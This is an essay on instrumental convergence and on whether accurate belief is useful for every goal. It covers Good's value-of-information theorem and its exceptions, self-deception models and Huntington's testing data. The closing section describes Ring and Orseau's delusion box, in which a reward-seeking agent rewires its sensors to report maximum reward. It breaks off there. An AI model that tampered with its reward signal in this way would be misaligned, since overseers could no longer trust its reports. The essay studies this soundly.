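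LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on a website about rationality and AI, explains that an agent can seek a convergent means without a separate drive to seek it. People buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, an agent that wanted only paperclips would estimate how many more it could make if it knew a fact, and would learn the fact if the gain was worth the effort. Human curiosity, by contrast, is a separate drive that natural selection gave us.

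An agent that wanted paperclips and one that wanted diamonds might both learn a great deal, but much of what they learned would be different. According to LessWrong, a broad strategy such as acquiring resources is more likely to be convergent than a narrow one such as mining with pickaxes. Similarly, an agent with almost any goal has reason to learn what it needs to know, but only some goals require knowing the price of steel wire. If someone changed the first agent's goal to diamonds, it would already know how to learn, but it might have to learn about carbon from the beginning.

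### From useful to sought

Philosophers and AI writers alike can easily run together three claims:

- Accurate belief helps with most goals.
- Most agents will seek it.
- An agent that has it will keep it when its own goal changes.

The claim that accurate belief is useful for almost any goal can be trivially true. Gallow (2024) points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful by definition. He says birthday candles are useful in the same sense, provided they cost nothing. Likewise, if we define accurate belief as costless knowledge of whatever matters to your goal, it will be useful for every goal, but we won't have learned whether any particular knowledge is worth having.

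We also have to decide how to count goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a function that assigns every complete way the world could be a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her desires. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many such functions favour one and infinitely many favour the other, so Gallow considers how likely each preference is. He supposes that Sia's function is random and asks whether, given *n* options, she is more likely than 1/*n* to choose a certain one. He finds that she tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more choices later, but finds no such tendency towards cognitive enhancement.

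This seems to refute the claim that better cognition is convergent, but the result depends heavily on the random desires. They cover complete worlds, including what Sia has learned, so she is as likely to dislike having learned something as to like it. Decision theorists can prove that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, but only if she doesn't mind the learning itself. Most human goals are more orderly. Someone who wants apples wants them just as much however many books she has read, and knowledge is often useful for goals like hers. In a discussion of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow defends the random desires as the most natural way to understand Bostrom's claim, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question, because "most goals" has no clear meaning without a distribution. I think we can safely say that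 accuracy is widely useful for goals about things other than the agent's own mind, such as crops or paperclips, but Gallow's result shows that we can't safely say this for all possible goals.

Even if accuracy is useful for most goals, agents may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer what agents will pursue from what would help them achieve their goals. Gallow makes the same criticism. He says that being a billionaire would help him, but he is not likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind would delay the milk.

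A means also has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. LessWrong's example is a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which will get you there but is a bad choice if someone else is selling one for $400. The grower could spend years learning to predict frost, or she could light the heaters every night in April. If fuel is cheap enough, lighting them every night is better, even though accurate forecasts would be useful.

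An agent's other goals can also stop it from pursuing something useful. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. While the grower still had apples to sell, she might have profited from knowing what her competitors planned to charge, but she would not have opened their post to find out.

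These criticisms were mostly aimed at the claim that machines will seek power, and some apply less strongly to accuracy. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that many intelligent agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Sharadin argues that neither of the leading accounts of what it means to promote a goal supports the claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligent agent reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. Accurate belief can be widely useful even if agents don't want extreme amounts of knowledge.

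An agent also needs some knowledge to choose any means, as Kornblith's toasters illustrate. Sia can fetch the milk without becoming smarter or richer, but she is unlikely to succeed if she is wrong about where the shop is. The criticisms therefore weaken the claim that agents will keep improving their beliefs more than they weaken the claim that agents need some true beliefs.

### From sought to kept

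Even if most agents seek accurate beliefs, a given agent may not keep hers as her goals change. Suppose that knowing how to read a weather map is useful for 95% of goals, and that each new goal an agent gets is random. The knowledge then has a 95% chance of being useful for her next goal, but only about a 60% chance of being useful for all of her next ten. Nozick's "almost" therefore matters more when goals change more often. If the agent forgets what she isn't using, she may lose the knowledge after just one goal for which it isn't useful.

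However, real goals don't change at random. Thorstad makes a related point about a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who showed that, in a certain sense, most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards favour keeping its options open. Thorstad argues that we can infer little from this about how a particular agent will behave. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if we swapped the numbers, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way.

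Whether an agent's beliefs will stay useful also depends on how her goals tend to change. The grower's new goal was close to her old one, so much of what she knew about soil was useful for both. This is probably common, because people tend to take up things they have already come across. But goals can also change in ways that make accuracy less useful. A man who keeps failing as a painter might stop caring about painting well and want only to think well of himself. An accurate view of his pictures, which would have helped him paint better, would then get in the way of what he wants.

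Bostrom and Omohundro might reply that rational agents will usually protect their goals, so such changes should be rare. Gallow's results give this some support. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent can change its goal without being irrational, so we can't assume that only badly designed or confused agents will do so.

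Finally, keeping a belief accurate often takes more work than holding it. The acidity of the grower's soil changes slowly, so what she knows about it will be roughly right for years even if she never tests it again. Her estimate of the cider price may be wrong within a month unless she keeps reading the market reports, and she has little reason to read them if she wants a meadow.

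## When free information helps and when it harms

The grower has stopped reading the market reports partly because reading them takes time. Could learning still harm her if it took no time or money? In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can never expect to do worse by learning free information before acting. His proof applies to any goal that meets those conditions, so it is the most exact form of the claim that the value of accuracy doesn't depend on what an agent wants. We can also use it to identify exactly where that claim fails.

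### Good's theorem

A carter taking a load to market can cross a bridge, which he thinks has a 0.7 probability of being sound, or go round by the road. Crossing pays him 10 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't, while the road pays 6 either way. Without more information, he expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from the bridge, so he crosses. Now suppose the innkeeper knows whether the bridge is sound and will tell him for free. The carter will cross if it is sound and take the road if it isn't, so before he asks he expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, which makes the innkeeper's answer worth 8.8 − 7 = 1.8 to him.

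| | Bridge sound (0.7) | Bridge unsound (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Take the road | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

Without the answer, the carter must pick one row for both columns, so he can expect at most the larger of the two row averages. Once he has the answer, he can pick the better entry in each column. Bradley and Steele (2016) use a table like this in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* to explain that the theorem holds because the average of the column maxima is never below the larger row average.

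The general proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out in Good's own notation, is short. An agent is choosing among acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and is unsure which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. If she acts now, she expects

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

If she first makes a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, she expects

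Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

To compare these, write f(j, k) for P(Eₖ) Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ, which is the part of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. Adding f(j, k) over all the results gives the expected utility of Aⱼ as things stand now. So acting now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), and learning first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). Let A* be the act that looks best now. For each result, the best act given that result contributes at least as much as A* does, because A* is still available. Adding up over the results gives

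Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

An informed agent can always do what she would have done without the information. The information is worthless only if some single act is best whatever the result, and even then it does no harm.

An observation can be useful without settling the question. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth) describes a race between two horses that you think equally likely to win. A bet on either wins $1 or loses $2, so you would rather not bet. But a weather forecast will raise one horse's chances to 3/4, whichever way it turns out, and a bet on that horse then has an expected value of 25 cents. The favoured horse can still lose; Good's guarantee is only about what you can expect beforehand. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended Good's result to evidence that leaves you uncertain what you have observed.

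Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957 about a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding him, and another given everything we know. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct, so he asked why we should bet on the basis of the second. Good answered that we can expect to win more that way. Others had reached much the same idea earlier. Torsell finds a version in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Brian Skyrms found one in two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey.

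### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's proof needs several assumptions about the agent and her situation:

- The payoffs don't depend on what she knows. A sound bridge pays the carter 10 whether or not he knew it was sound.
- She updates correctly on what she learns, and is certain beforehand that she will.
- The one who learns and the one who acts share a goal. If the carter will want something else by the time he reaches the bridge, he may prefer his later self not to know.
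- Nobody reacts to her learning, and the observation doesn't interfere with what she is observing.

Skyrms illustrates the last point in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.

Good also relies on a standard theory of rational choice, in which the agent has a single probability for each hypothesis and maximises expected utility. He treats the possible results of an observation as a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true and the agent learns which.

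The argument does not depend on what the agent wants. Suppose the carter has insured the cart for more than it is worth and would like to lose it. Crossing now pays him 10 if the bridge is unsound and 0 if it is sound, while taking the road pays 2. Uninformed, he crosses and expects 3. Informed, he crosses only if the bridge is unsound and expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so the innkeeper's answer is worth 1.4 to him. The same fact is useful to him and to the honest carter, even though they want opposite outcomes.

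The theorem therefore applies to the grower's meadow as it did to her orchard. A change of goal can make a free fact worthless to her, as it did with the price of cider, because a fact that can't affect her decisions has no value to her. But it can't make the fact's value negative while the assumptions hold. The proof doesn't cover facts that take money, time or effort to learn.

### Knowledge that changes the payoffs

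*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, begins with a choice between a crime novel and a biography. You prefer the novel for its suspense. Before choosing, you can read a free summary of its plot that reveals the villain. If you read the summary, you will no longer enjoy the novel and will choose the biography instead. So you rationally prefer to choose without reading the summary, even though it is free.

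Bradley and Steele would not count this as an exception, because knowing the ending directly changes how much the book is worth to you, and they don't consider information free when it does that. Alternatively, we could describe reading a thriller in suspense and reading it when you already know the villain as two different acts, only one of which is still available after you read the summary. The theorem holds under either description, but the summary still isn't worth reading. An agent whose goals depend on its own beliefs will often be in this position.

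Schwarz thinks the example also reveals a more general problem. You might learn from the summary that the butler did it, but you also learn that you now *know* who did it, and this second fact spoils the book. If we list everything you might learn in full, each item includes the fact that you have learned it, so the list leaves out the possibility that you never looked. He argues that the same is true of every realistic observation. It hardly matters in the carter's case, because his knowing about the bridge doesn't make it weaker.

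### Learning that other people respond to

Another of Schwarz's examples involves a reliable predictor and two boxes. If she predicted that you would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that you wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which you expect to be worth $1. If you do look, you will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which you currently expect to be worth only 50 cents, so it is better not to look.

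Whether or not it is raining, you can tell in advance that looking would move you from a probability of one half to near certainty about the prediction. In the cases Good had in mind, the probabilities you might end up with average out to the one you started with. They don't here, because the predictor arranged the money according to whether you would look.

Schwarz's calculation assumes causal decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what it would bring about. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on how good the news would be if you learned you had done it, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails there too. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box contains $1,000. You may take the opaque box or both, and the predictor is also accurate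 about people who first accept a free look inside the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist will refuse to look, because after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and learning that she would take both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

Skyrms counted this against evidential decision theory and argued that the theorem still holds in causal decision theory. Schwarz disagrees and offers another case. A psychologist has worked out which box you would take if you had no evidence either way, and has put $1 in it. Someone who saw her do it hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90% sure the note is right. You can expect the whole dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it.

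Predictors this good may never exist, but people respond to one another's knowledge all the time. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that ignorance can be an advantage in bargaining. Suppose two parachutists land some distance apart in rough country. If one announces over the radio that he is staying where he is and that his receiver is broken, the other has to walk to him. If his receiver worked, he would have to listen to arguments about who should walk. Similarly, a threat can't influence someone who can't hear it, so a blackmailer who knows his target can't hear him has no reason to make one.

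The first parachutist benefits from the other man's *belief* that he can't hear. If he could keep a working receiver secret, he would do at least as well by listening, since he could ignore the arguments and might learn that a patrol was coming. So the theorem holds again when nobody reacts to his having the information.

### Distrust of one's future self

A person may also doubt that she will make good use of what she learns. Neth imagines Ann, who knows that a coin is fair and can bet on the second of two flips. As with the horses, a bet wins $1 or loses $2, so she would rather not bet. Somebody offers to tell her the result of the first flip. If she reasons correctly, she will ignore it and gain nothing from it, because the flips are independent. But she thinks that with some probability ε she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% confident that the second flip will differ from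 the first, and bet accordingly. That bet has an expected value of −50 cents, so being told is worth −ε/2 dollars to her.

In a second example, the information is useful. A coin has an unknown bias, and Ann's probability that the second flip will match the first is 2/3. She can bet a dollar at even odds or make a bigger bet that wins $2 or loses $10. After seeing one flip, she should make the small bet, which is then worth 1/3 of a dollar. But with probability ε she will overreact and become 90% confident. The two bets will then look equally good to her, and Neth supposes that she makes the big one, which by her present estimate is worth −$2. Seeing the flip is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is greater than 1/7.

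Neth proves that if Ann thinks there is any chance, however small, that she will make these mistakes, free information is harmful in at least one possible choice. This holds even if she never makes them. It would be unreasonable for her to be certain that she won't, since she might have a stroke, or remember falling for the gambler's fallacy last year. The proof assumes that outcomes can have any utility between 0 and 1, and that Ann's errors are unrelated to which act is best. If her errors tended to favor the best act, they might improve her decisions.

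This is less damaging to Good than it sounds, because Neth's theorem guarantees only that a harmful choice exists, and in his proof he picks the stakes to exploit the particular error. With ordinary stakes and a small ε, Ann should still look. Neth does show that doubts of this kind never increase the value of information, and he thinks they explain some sensible habits. Teachers mark papers anonymously because a student's last grade might influence them more than it should. Investors avoid checking their shares every day, and a person may refuse to listen to a manipulator even if everything he says is true.

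According to Skyrms, if an agent supposes that she will end up with a certain probability for something, her present probability, given that supposition, should be the same. The carter meets this condition if he trusts both the innkeeper and his own reasoning. Ulysses doesn't, because he expects the Sirens to convince him that the rocks are safe but thinks now that they would still be dangerous. So he has his ears stopped or his hands tied. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for any change of belief that satisfies the condition, including one that comes only from thinking.

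### Imprecise beliefs and aversion to risk

Other exceptions concern agents who don't fit the standard theory of choice. Bradley and Steele describe two urns with ten marbles in each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin will decide which urn a marble is drawn from, and you can bet on black, winning 3 or losing 1. The overall chance of black is 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Now someone offers to tell you which urn the coin has picked.

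If your beliefs have to be precise, you can treat the urns alike and keep your probability of black at 1/2. But many philosophers think that a person with so little evidence should have a range of probabilities. Once you know which urn it is, your probability of black ranges from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value from −1 to 3. If you cautiously judge options by their worst expected value, you will now refuse the bet and get 0. So before hearing which urn it is, you would pay almost 1 to avoid being told. Grünwald and Halpern likewise argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that people with this kind of uncertainty are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information.

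Bradley and Steele find paying to avoid free evidence hard to defend, and they blame the cautious rule for it. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only if another is better across the whole range of probabilities. Under that rule, you may pay to avoid the evidence, but you never have to.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found the same aversion in agents whose probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning the usual rule for adding probabilities can fail when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone will draw two whole numbers, and you think every whole number is equally likely each time. Before the draw, you think either number is as likely as the other to be larger. But whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so once you see it you will be certain that the second is larger. You therefore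 know in advance that seeing the first number will make you bet heavily on the second, at odds you now think are terrible. Real agents choose from finite lists, so this case is more relevant to the mathematics than to anyone's actual decisions.

Risk aversion matters more in practice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, use a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery will draw a number from 1 to 100, and the gambles pay these amounts in millions of dollars:

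| | Number is 1 | Number is 2–11 | Number is 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D to C because D guarantees them a million. Suppose they can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D, so the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D, so anyone consistent will choose either both A and C or both B and D. Either way, one of the two choices will go against their original preference, and for that pair they would rather not have the information.

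A maximiser of expected utility never faces this problem, because she can't prefer both A and D. This doesn't settle whether those preferences are irrational. Lara Buchak's theory of choice permits them, and Ahmed and Salow draw on her work to explain why a risk-averse person might fear free evidence. The evidence may move her closer to the truth and improve her bets, or mislead her and make them worse. In the standard theory the possible benefits always outweigh that danger, but someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may disagree. Buchak suggests that refusing the evidence would still be epistemically irrational. Bernhard Salow and Catrin Campbell-Moore reply that people who accept her view of risk can't say this.

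### Whether the theorem is true

Philosophers agree that an average of maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the averages, but they disagree about whether this shows that a rational agent should always accept free information. Schwarz says it clearly doesn't, and calls a central step of the proof a "hand-wavy shortcut". Ahmed and Salow think the proof is valid but its premises are too contentious for "look before you leap" to count as a platitude, even when looking is free.

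Besides the Allais case, they offer one in which you look at a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of sixty directions. If the hand is at 53, for example, a glance tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, you give each bet a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so you bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you bet on odd and lose. You know in advance that looking will lead you to lose 60 cents, so you shouldn't look.

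You could correct for this if you knew that your evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", because you could then work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't tell exactly what your evidence is, any more than you can tell exactly where the hand is. They also argue that even if a glance makes you favour the middle position, the problem remains with suitably priced bets, as long as you give each neighbouring position a probability above 0.25. I. J. Good's proof doesn't cover the case, because the things you might learn overlap and so don't form a partition. It is unclear how often ordinary perception works like this, and a bet on odd or even suits the example unusually well.

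Philosophers also disagree about what to conclude from the exceptions. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld observe that the standard theory, with a single, countably additive set of probabilities, is the only theory of rational choice they know of that never recommends paying to avoid free evidence. Some philosophers have used this as an argument for the standard theory. Neth thinks they are mistaken, since an agent like Ann satisfies the standard theory and still has reason to avoid evidence.

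Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing Good's advice with a principle they call Conditionality, which is that a rational agent will make what she does depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. This can't make her worse off, because she can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is. Conditionality follows from much weaker assumptions than Good's advice does, and none of their counterexamples to his advice affects it.

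This can work without the agent learning anything. Suppose the parish installs a gate that swings across the track whenever the bridge is unsound and turns carts onto the road. A carter who knows nothing about the gate or the bridge then has an expected value of 8.8, the same as if he had asked the innkeeper. So his goal gives him a reason to want his route to fit the state of the bridge, and an accurate belief is one way to achieve that. For most purposes it is the most adaptable way, because the gate doesn't help him if he wants to know whether the bridge is fit to photograph.

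### Declining to learn and believing something false

All these exceptions are reasons to leave a question unanswered, not to answer it wrongly. The carter who doesn't ask the innkeeper still believes the bridge has a 0.7 chance of being sound, which matches his evidence, and he expects 7. If the innkeeper always told him the opposite of the truth and he believed it, he would take the road when the bridge was sound and cross when it wasn't, and he could expect only 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2.

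He also gains nothing by deceiving himself. Suppose he talks his probability down from 0.7 to 0.5 because the bridge frightens him. He now thinks crossing is worth 5, so he takes the road and gets 6, when by his original estimate he could have expected 7. If he talks it up to 0.9 instead, he crosses as he would have anyway. The reason is simpler than Good's theorem, since an act chosen using a different probability can't have a higher expected value, by his original estimate, than the act that estimate favors. This holds for every goal, as long as the belief affects the outcome only through what he does.

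Ann, Ulysses and the parachutist with the broken receiver can all have honest beliefs in the sense used here. Ann and Ulysses avoid information because they want to keep acting on beliefs they now think are right. Ann stays at 1/2 for the second flip, and Ulysses still believes that the rocks are dangerous. The parachutist doesn't need to convince himself that his colleague has nothing to say.

The difference is less clear when a person already has the evidence. Good noted that Ayer had asked why we should use all the evidence we have, whereas the theorem might seem to show only why we should collect more. Good replied that what we already know is like a record, and that consulting it is another free observation. Bradley and Steele think he confused two separate principles, but his reply does describe something people do. A carter who remembers that a friend's cart went through the bridge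 last winter, and takes care not to think about it, has declined to consult the record. If he then tells himself that he has no reason to worry, he has gone from avoiding a question to believing something his evidence doesn't support.

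## Goals that are about the agent's own beliefs

The carter gains nothing by talking himself out of his fear that the bridge is unsafe, because he only wants to be paid, and his beliefs affect his pay only through the route he picks. But suppose he also wants a pleasant morning. He will enjoy the hour's drive there more if he thinks the bridge is sound, whatever he finds when he arrives. A false belief can then directly give him something he wants, so the argument that self-deception can't help him no longer applies.

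The carter now has a belief-dependent goal, since his satisfaction depends partly on what he believes. A person can also benefit from a belief without having such a goal. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, mention that a student with exam nerves might do worse after a low score on a practice test. If she only wants a good mark, her confidence is a means to it, whereas the carter wants peace of mind for its own sake.

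Some goals about an agent's own beliefs favour accuracy, but others don't. A curious person wants to know the truth, whatever it is, while a carter might want to believe that a bridge is sound even if it isn't. These cases are especially clear examples of how an agent's final goals can determine whether accuracy is useful to it. Two carters with the same evidence, cart and choice of routes can differ in whether they benefit from knowing the truth, just because one of them minds being afraid.

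### What comfort is worth

In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a model in which feelings about the future, such as hope and anxiety, count as part of a person's utility. Economists usually assume that people care only about what happens to them, not about what they expect to happen. The model can explain why someone would refuse free information. Suppose a man has a 50% chance of carrying a gene for a fatal disease. Put his dread at 0 if he is sure he doesn't have it, 10 if he is sure he does, and 2 while he is unsure. A test would leave him at 0 or 10, which is 5 on average, so he will refuse it unless the better decisions it allows are worth more than 3 to him. If his dread rose in proportion to the probability he assigns to having the gene, it would average 5 with or without the test, and he would have no reason to avoid it.

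The man's credence stays at the 50% his evidence supports, so he is ignorant but not deceived. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues contrast this with Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's 2005 model, in which an untested man can believe anything from 0% to 100%. Leahy (2017) defines wishful thinking as choosing to believe what you would like to be true. He says a model of it needs some benefit from beliefs besides accuracy, and something that limits which beliefs people choose.

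In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would give a person the highest average well-being over her life. The benefit they consider is the pleasure of looking forward to good things. The main limit is that people act on what they believe, so nobody can enjoy expecting to be rich while saving as if she will be poor. People also can't believe in something they know to be impossible, so they have to buy a lottery ticket before they can look forward to winning.

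A simplified example shows why the answer is rarely the truth. A novelist has to decide how many copies of her book to print. Her evidence supports an estimate of *m* thousand sales, and she prints as many copies as she expects to sell. If she talks herself into expecting *m* + *x* thousand, she prints *x* thousand more than she should, and we can suppose that this adds *x*²/2 to her expected losses. But she also spends the year looking forward to her sales, and each extra thousand she expects gives her pleasure worth *a*. Her net gain from the bias is

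*ax* − *x*²/2.

Her net gain changes at a rate of *a* − *x* as *x* increases, so the best bias is *x* = *a*, where the net gain is *a*²/2. If *a* is 0.2, she does best to overestimate her sales by 200 copies. If she overestimates by 400, the pleasure and the losses cancel out, and beyond that she would be better off with an accurate estimate.

In this example, any positive *a* makes some error worthwhile, because a small error adds very little loss. If the novelist overestimates by 20 copies, her pleasure is worth 0.004 and her added loss is 0.0002, a twentieth as much. The loss is so small because her original print run was the best she could choose, and a small departure from the best choice usually makes very little difference. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern in decisions about saving and investment. Higher stakes reduce the error without removing it. If the loss from printing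 mistakes is *k* times as large, the best bias is *a*/*k*. This fits Brunnermeier and Parker's observation that weather forecasters and people who set published betting odds are very accurate.

The result depends on self-deception having no drawbacks of its own. Suppose the novelist has to dodge her editor and hide her old royalty statements to stay optimistic, and this makes her worse off by *b* for each thousand copies of bias. Her best bias is *a* − *b* if *a* is greater than *b*, and zero otherwise. So someone who wants only a little comfort and finds it hard to fool herself may do best by believing the truth. Someone who hates disappointment may do best by expecting too little, since her *a* is negative.

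Whether accuracy is best for the novelist therefore depends on her final goal. Brunnermeier and Parker note that accurate beliefs would be best if well-being did not include the pleasures of anticipation and memory. If the novelist stopped caring about the year of waiting and wanted only the money, the best amount of bias for her would fall to zero, even though her book and readers were the same. If she came to care more about the waiting, the best amount of bias would grow.

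People with identical goals and evidence may end up with different beliefs. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors trade a risky asset. In equilibrium, 78% of them are too optimistic about it and buy it, and the other 22% are too pessimistic and bet against it, so all of them can look forward to making money.

Brunnermeier and Parker say that people don't consciously choose the best bias. The novelist couldn't, because she would have to know *m* to add 0.2 to it, and if she knew *m*, she couldn't sincerely expect more. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people approach a problem with automatic optimism and correct it by careful thought when enough is at stake. In their model, people don't know that their beliefs are biased and can't work out the true probabilities from them.

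Russell Golman and George Loewenstein avoid this difficulty by supposing that people control what they think about rather than what they believe. In their model, an unpleasant belief hurts more the more attention we pay to it, and surprising news attracts attention. Trimmer and colleagues apply this to a man who thinks he has HIV with probability *p* and will take medicine only if he tests positive. He avoids the test if

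*pm* + *wH* < (*w*⁺ − *w*)*pd*.

Here *m* is how much the medicine would help him if he were infected, *H* is how uncertain he is, and *d* is how unpleasant it is to think that he has HIV. His attention to the question is *w* now and would be *w*⁺ after a positive result. The left side is what he gains from the test, through treatment and satisfied curiosity, and the right side is the extra distress. If posters on his way to work keep reminding him of the question, *w* rises, he becomes more curious, and he may decide to take the test after all. Until then, his credence can be perfectly accurate even though he doesn't dwell on the question.

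### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a hereditary brain disease that usually appears between age 30 and 50 and causes death about twenty years later. It affects movement, thought and mood, and has no cure. Anyone with one affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited it. Since 1993 people have been able to learn for certain from a blood test whether they will develop the disease, which would help them decide when to have children and retire. The laboratory charges $200 to $300.

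*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people at risk for Huntington disease who had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7% took the test, and only about 5% took it before anyone had observed signs of the disease.

Participants who stayed untested were also too optimistic. At each visit, an examiner looked for signs of the disease but did not tell participants what the signs suggested. As the signs grew stronger and the real probability of having the gene approached 100%, participants' average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among those whose examiner was at least 99% confident they had it, 11% said there was no chance they did.

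They also acted on this optimism. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, and much more likely to make major financial changes. People who were unsure mostly behaved like those who knew they didn't have it, and on most measures this was true even of those with more than a 90% chance of having it.

Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. A person is sick with probability *p* and has to choose a way of life suited to sickness or to health. Being healthy and living accordingly is worth 1, being sick and living accordingly is worth 0, and living as if healthy when sick is worth −Ω. She also enjoys what she expects, with weight δ. If she doesn't take the test and believes that she is healthy, she gets δ from anticipation and then, on average, (1 − *p*) − *p*Ω from her life.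 If she takes the test, she can no longer choose her belief and gets (1 + δ)(1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other, a free test is worth

*p*(Ω − δ).

With *p* at 0.5 and Ω at 0.3, someone who ignores anticipation (δ = 0) values the test at 0.15. Someone with δ at 0.5 values it at −0.1 and would rather not take it. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that what she knows makes no difference to her payoffs. The formula also fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their signs got worse. If Ω is greater than δ, the value of the test rises with *p* until *p* is high enough that a person would start living as if she were sick.

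Other explanations may account for part of this. Early signs are easy to miss, but Oster and colleagues allowed for that when they calculated the real probabilities and still found too much optimism. The disease can also cause confusion, but people with only slight signs also failed to update, and confusion wouldn't explain why the errors were mostly optimistic. Some people may have avoided the test because they feared that others would see the result, since many of those who took it paid for it themselves, probably to keep it private. But that wouldn't explain why they underestimated their risk.

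Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that rules out cost as a reason for refusing information. Participants could learn whether they had either of two herpes viruses, and avoiding a result meant giving up $10. Five percent paid to avoid the result for HSV-1, and 16% did so for HSV-2, which most participants considered more serious. Most people didn't want to avoid the news enough to pay, which suggests that δ varies a good deal from person to person.

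### The delusion box

A machine can have a goal of this kind without having feelings, if its designers define success by its sensor readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Ring and Orseau considered what such a machine would do if it could change those readings.

Their agents are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could do this, but researchers can use the model to study what an agent would do if it made no mistakes.

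Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a program, which can replace the world's output with anything the agent likes. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that reason in the same way but want different things. They argue for what each agent would do but don't prove it rigorously.

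The reward-seeking agent's goal is to maximize its reward signal, so it programs the box to report the maximum, 1, at every step. Suppose it assigns probability *P* to the box existing and would earn an average reward of *r* in a world with a box if it didn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, it will use the box when it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists.

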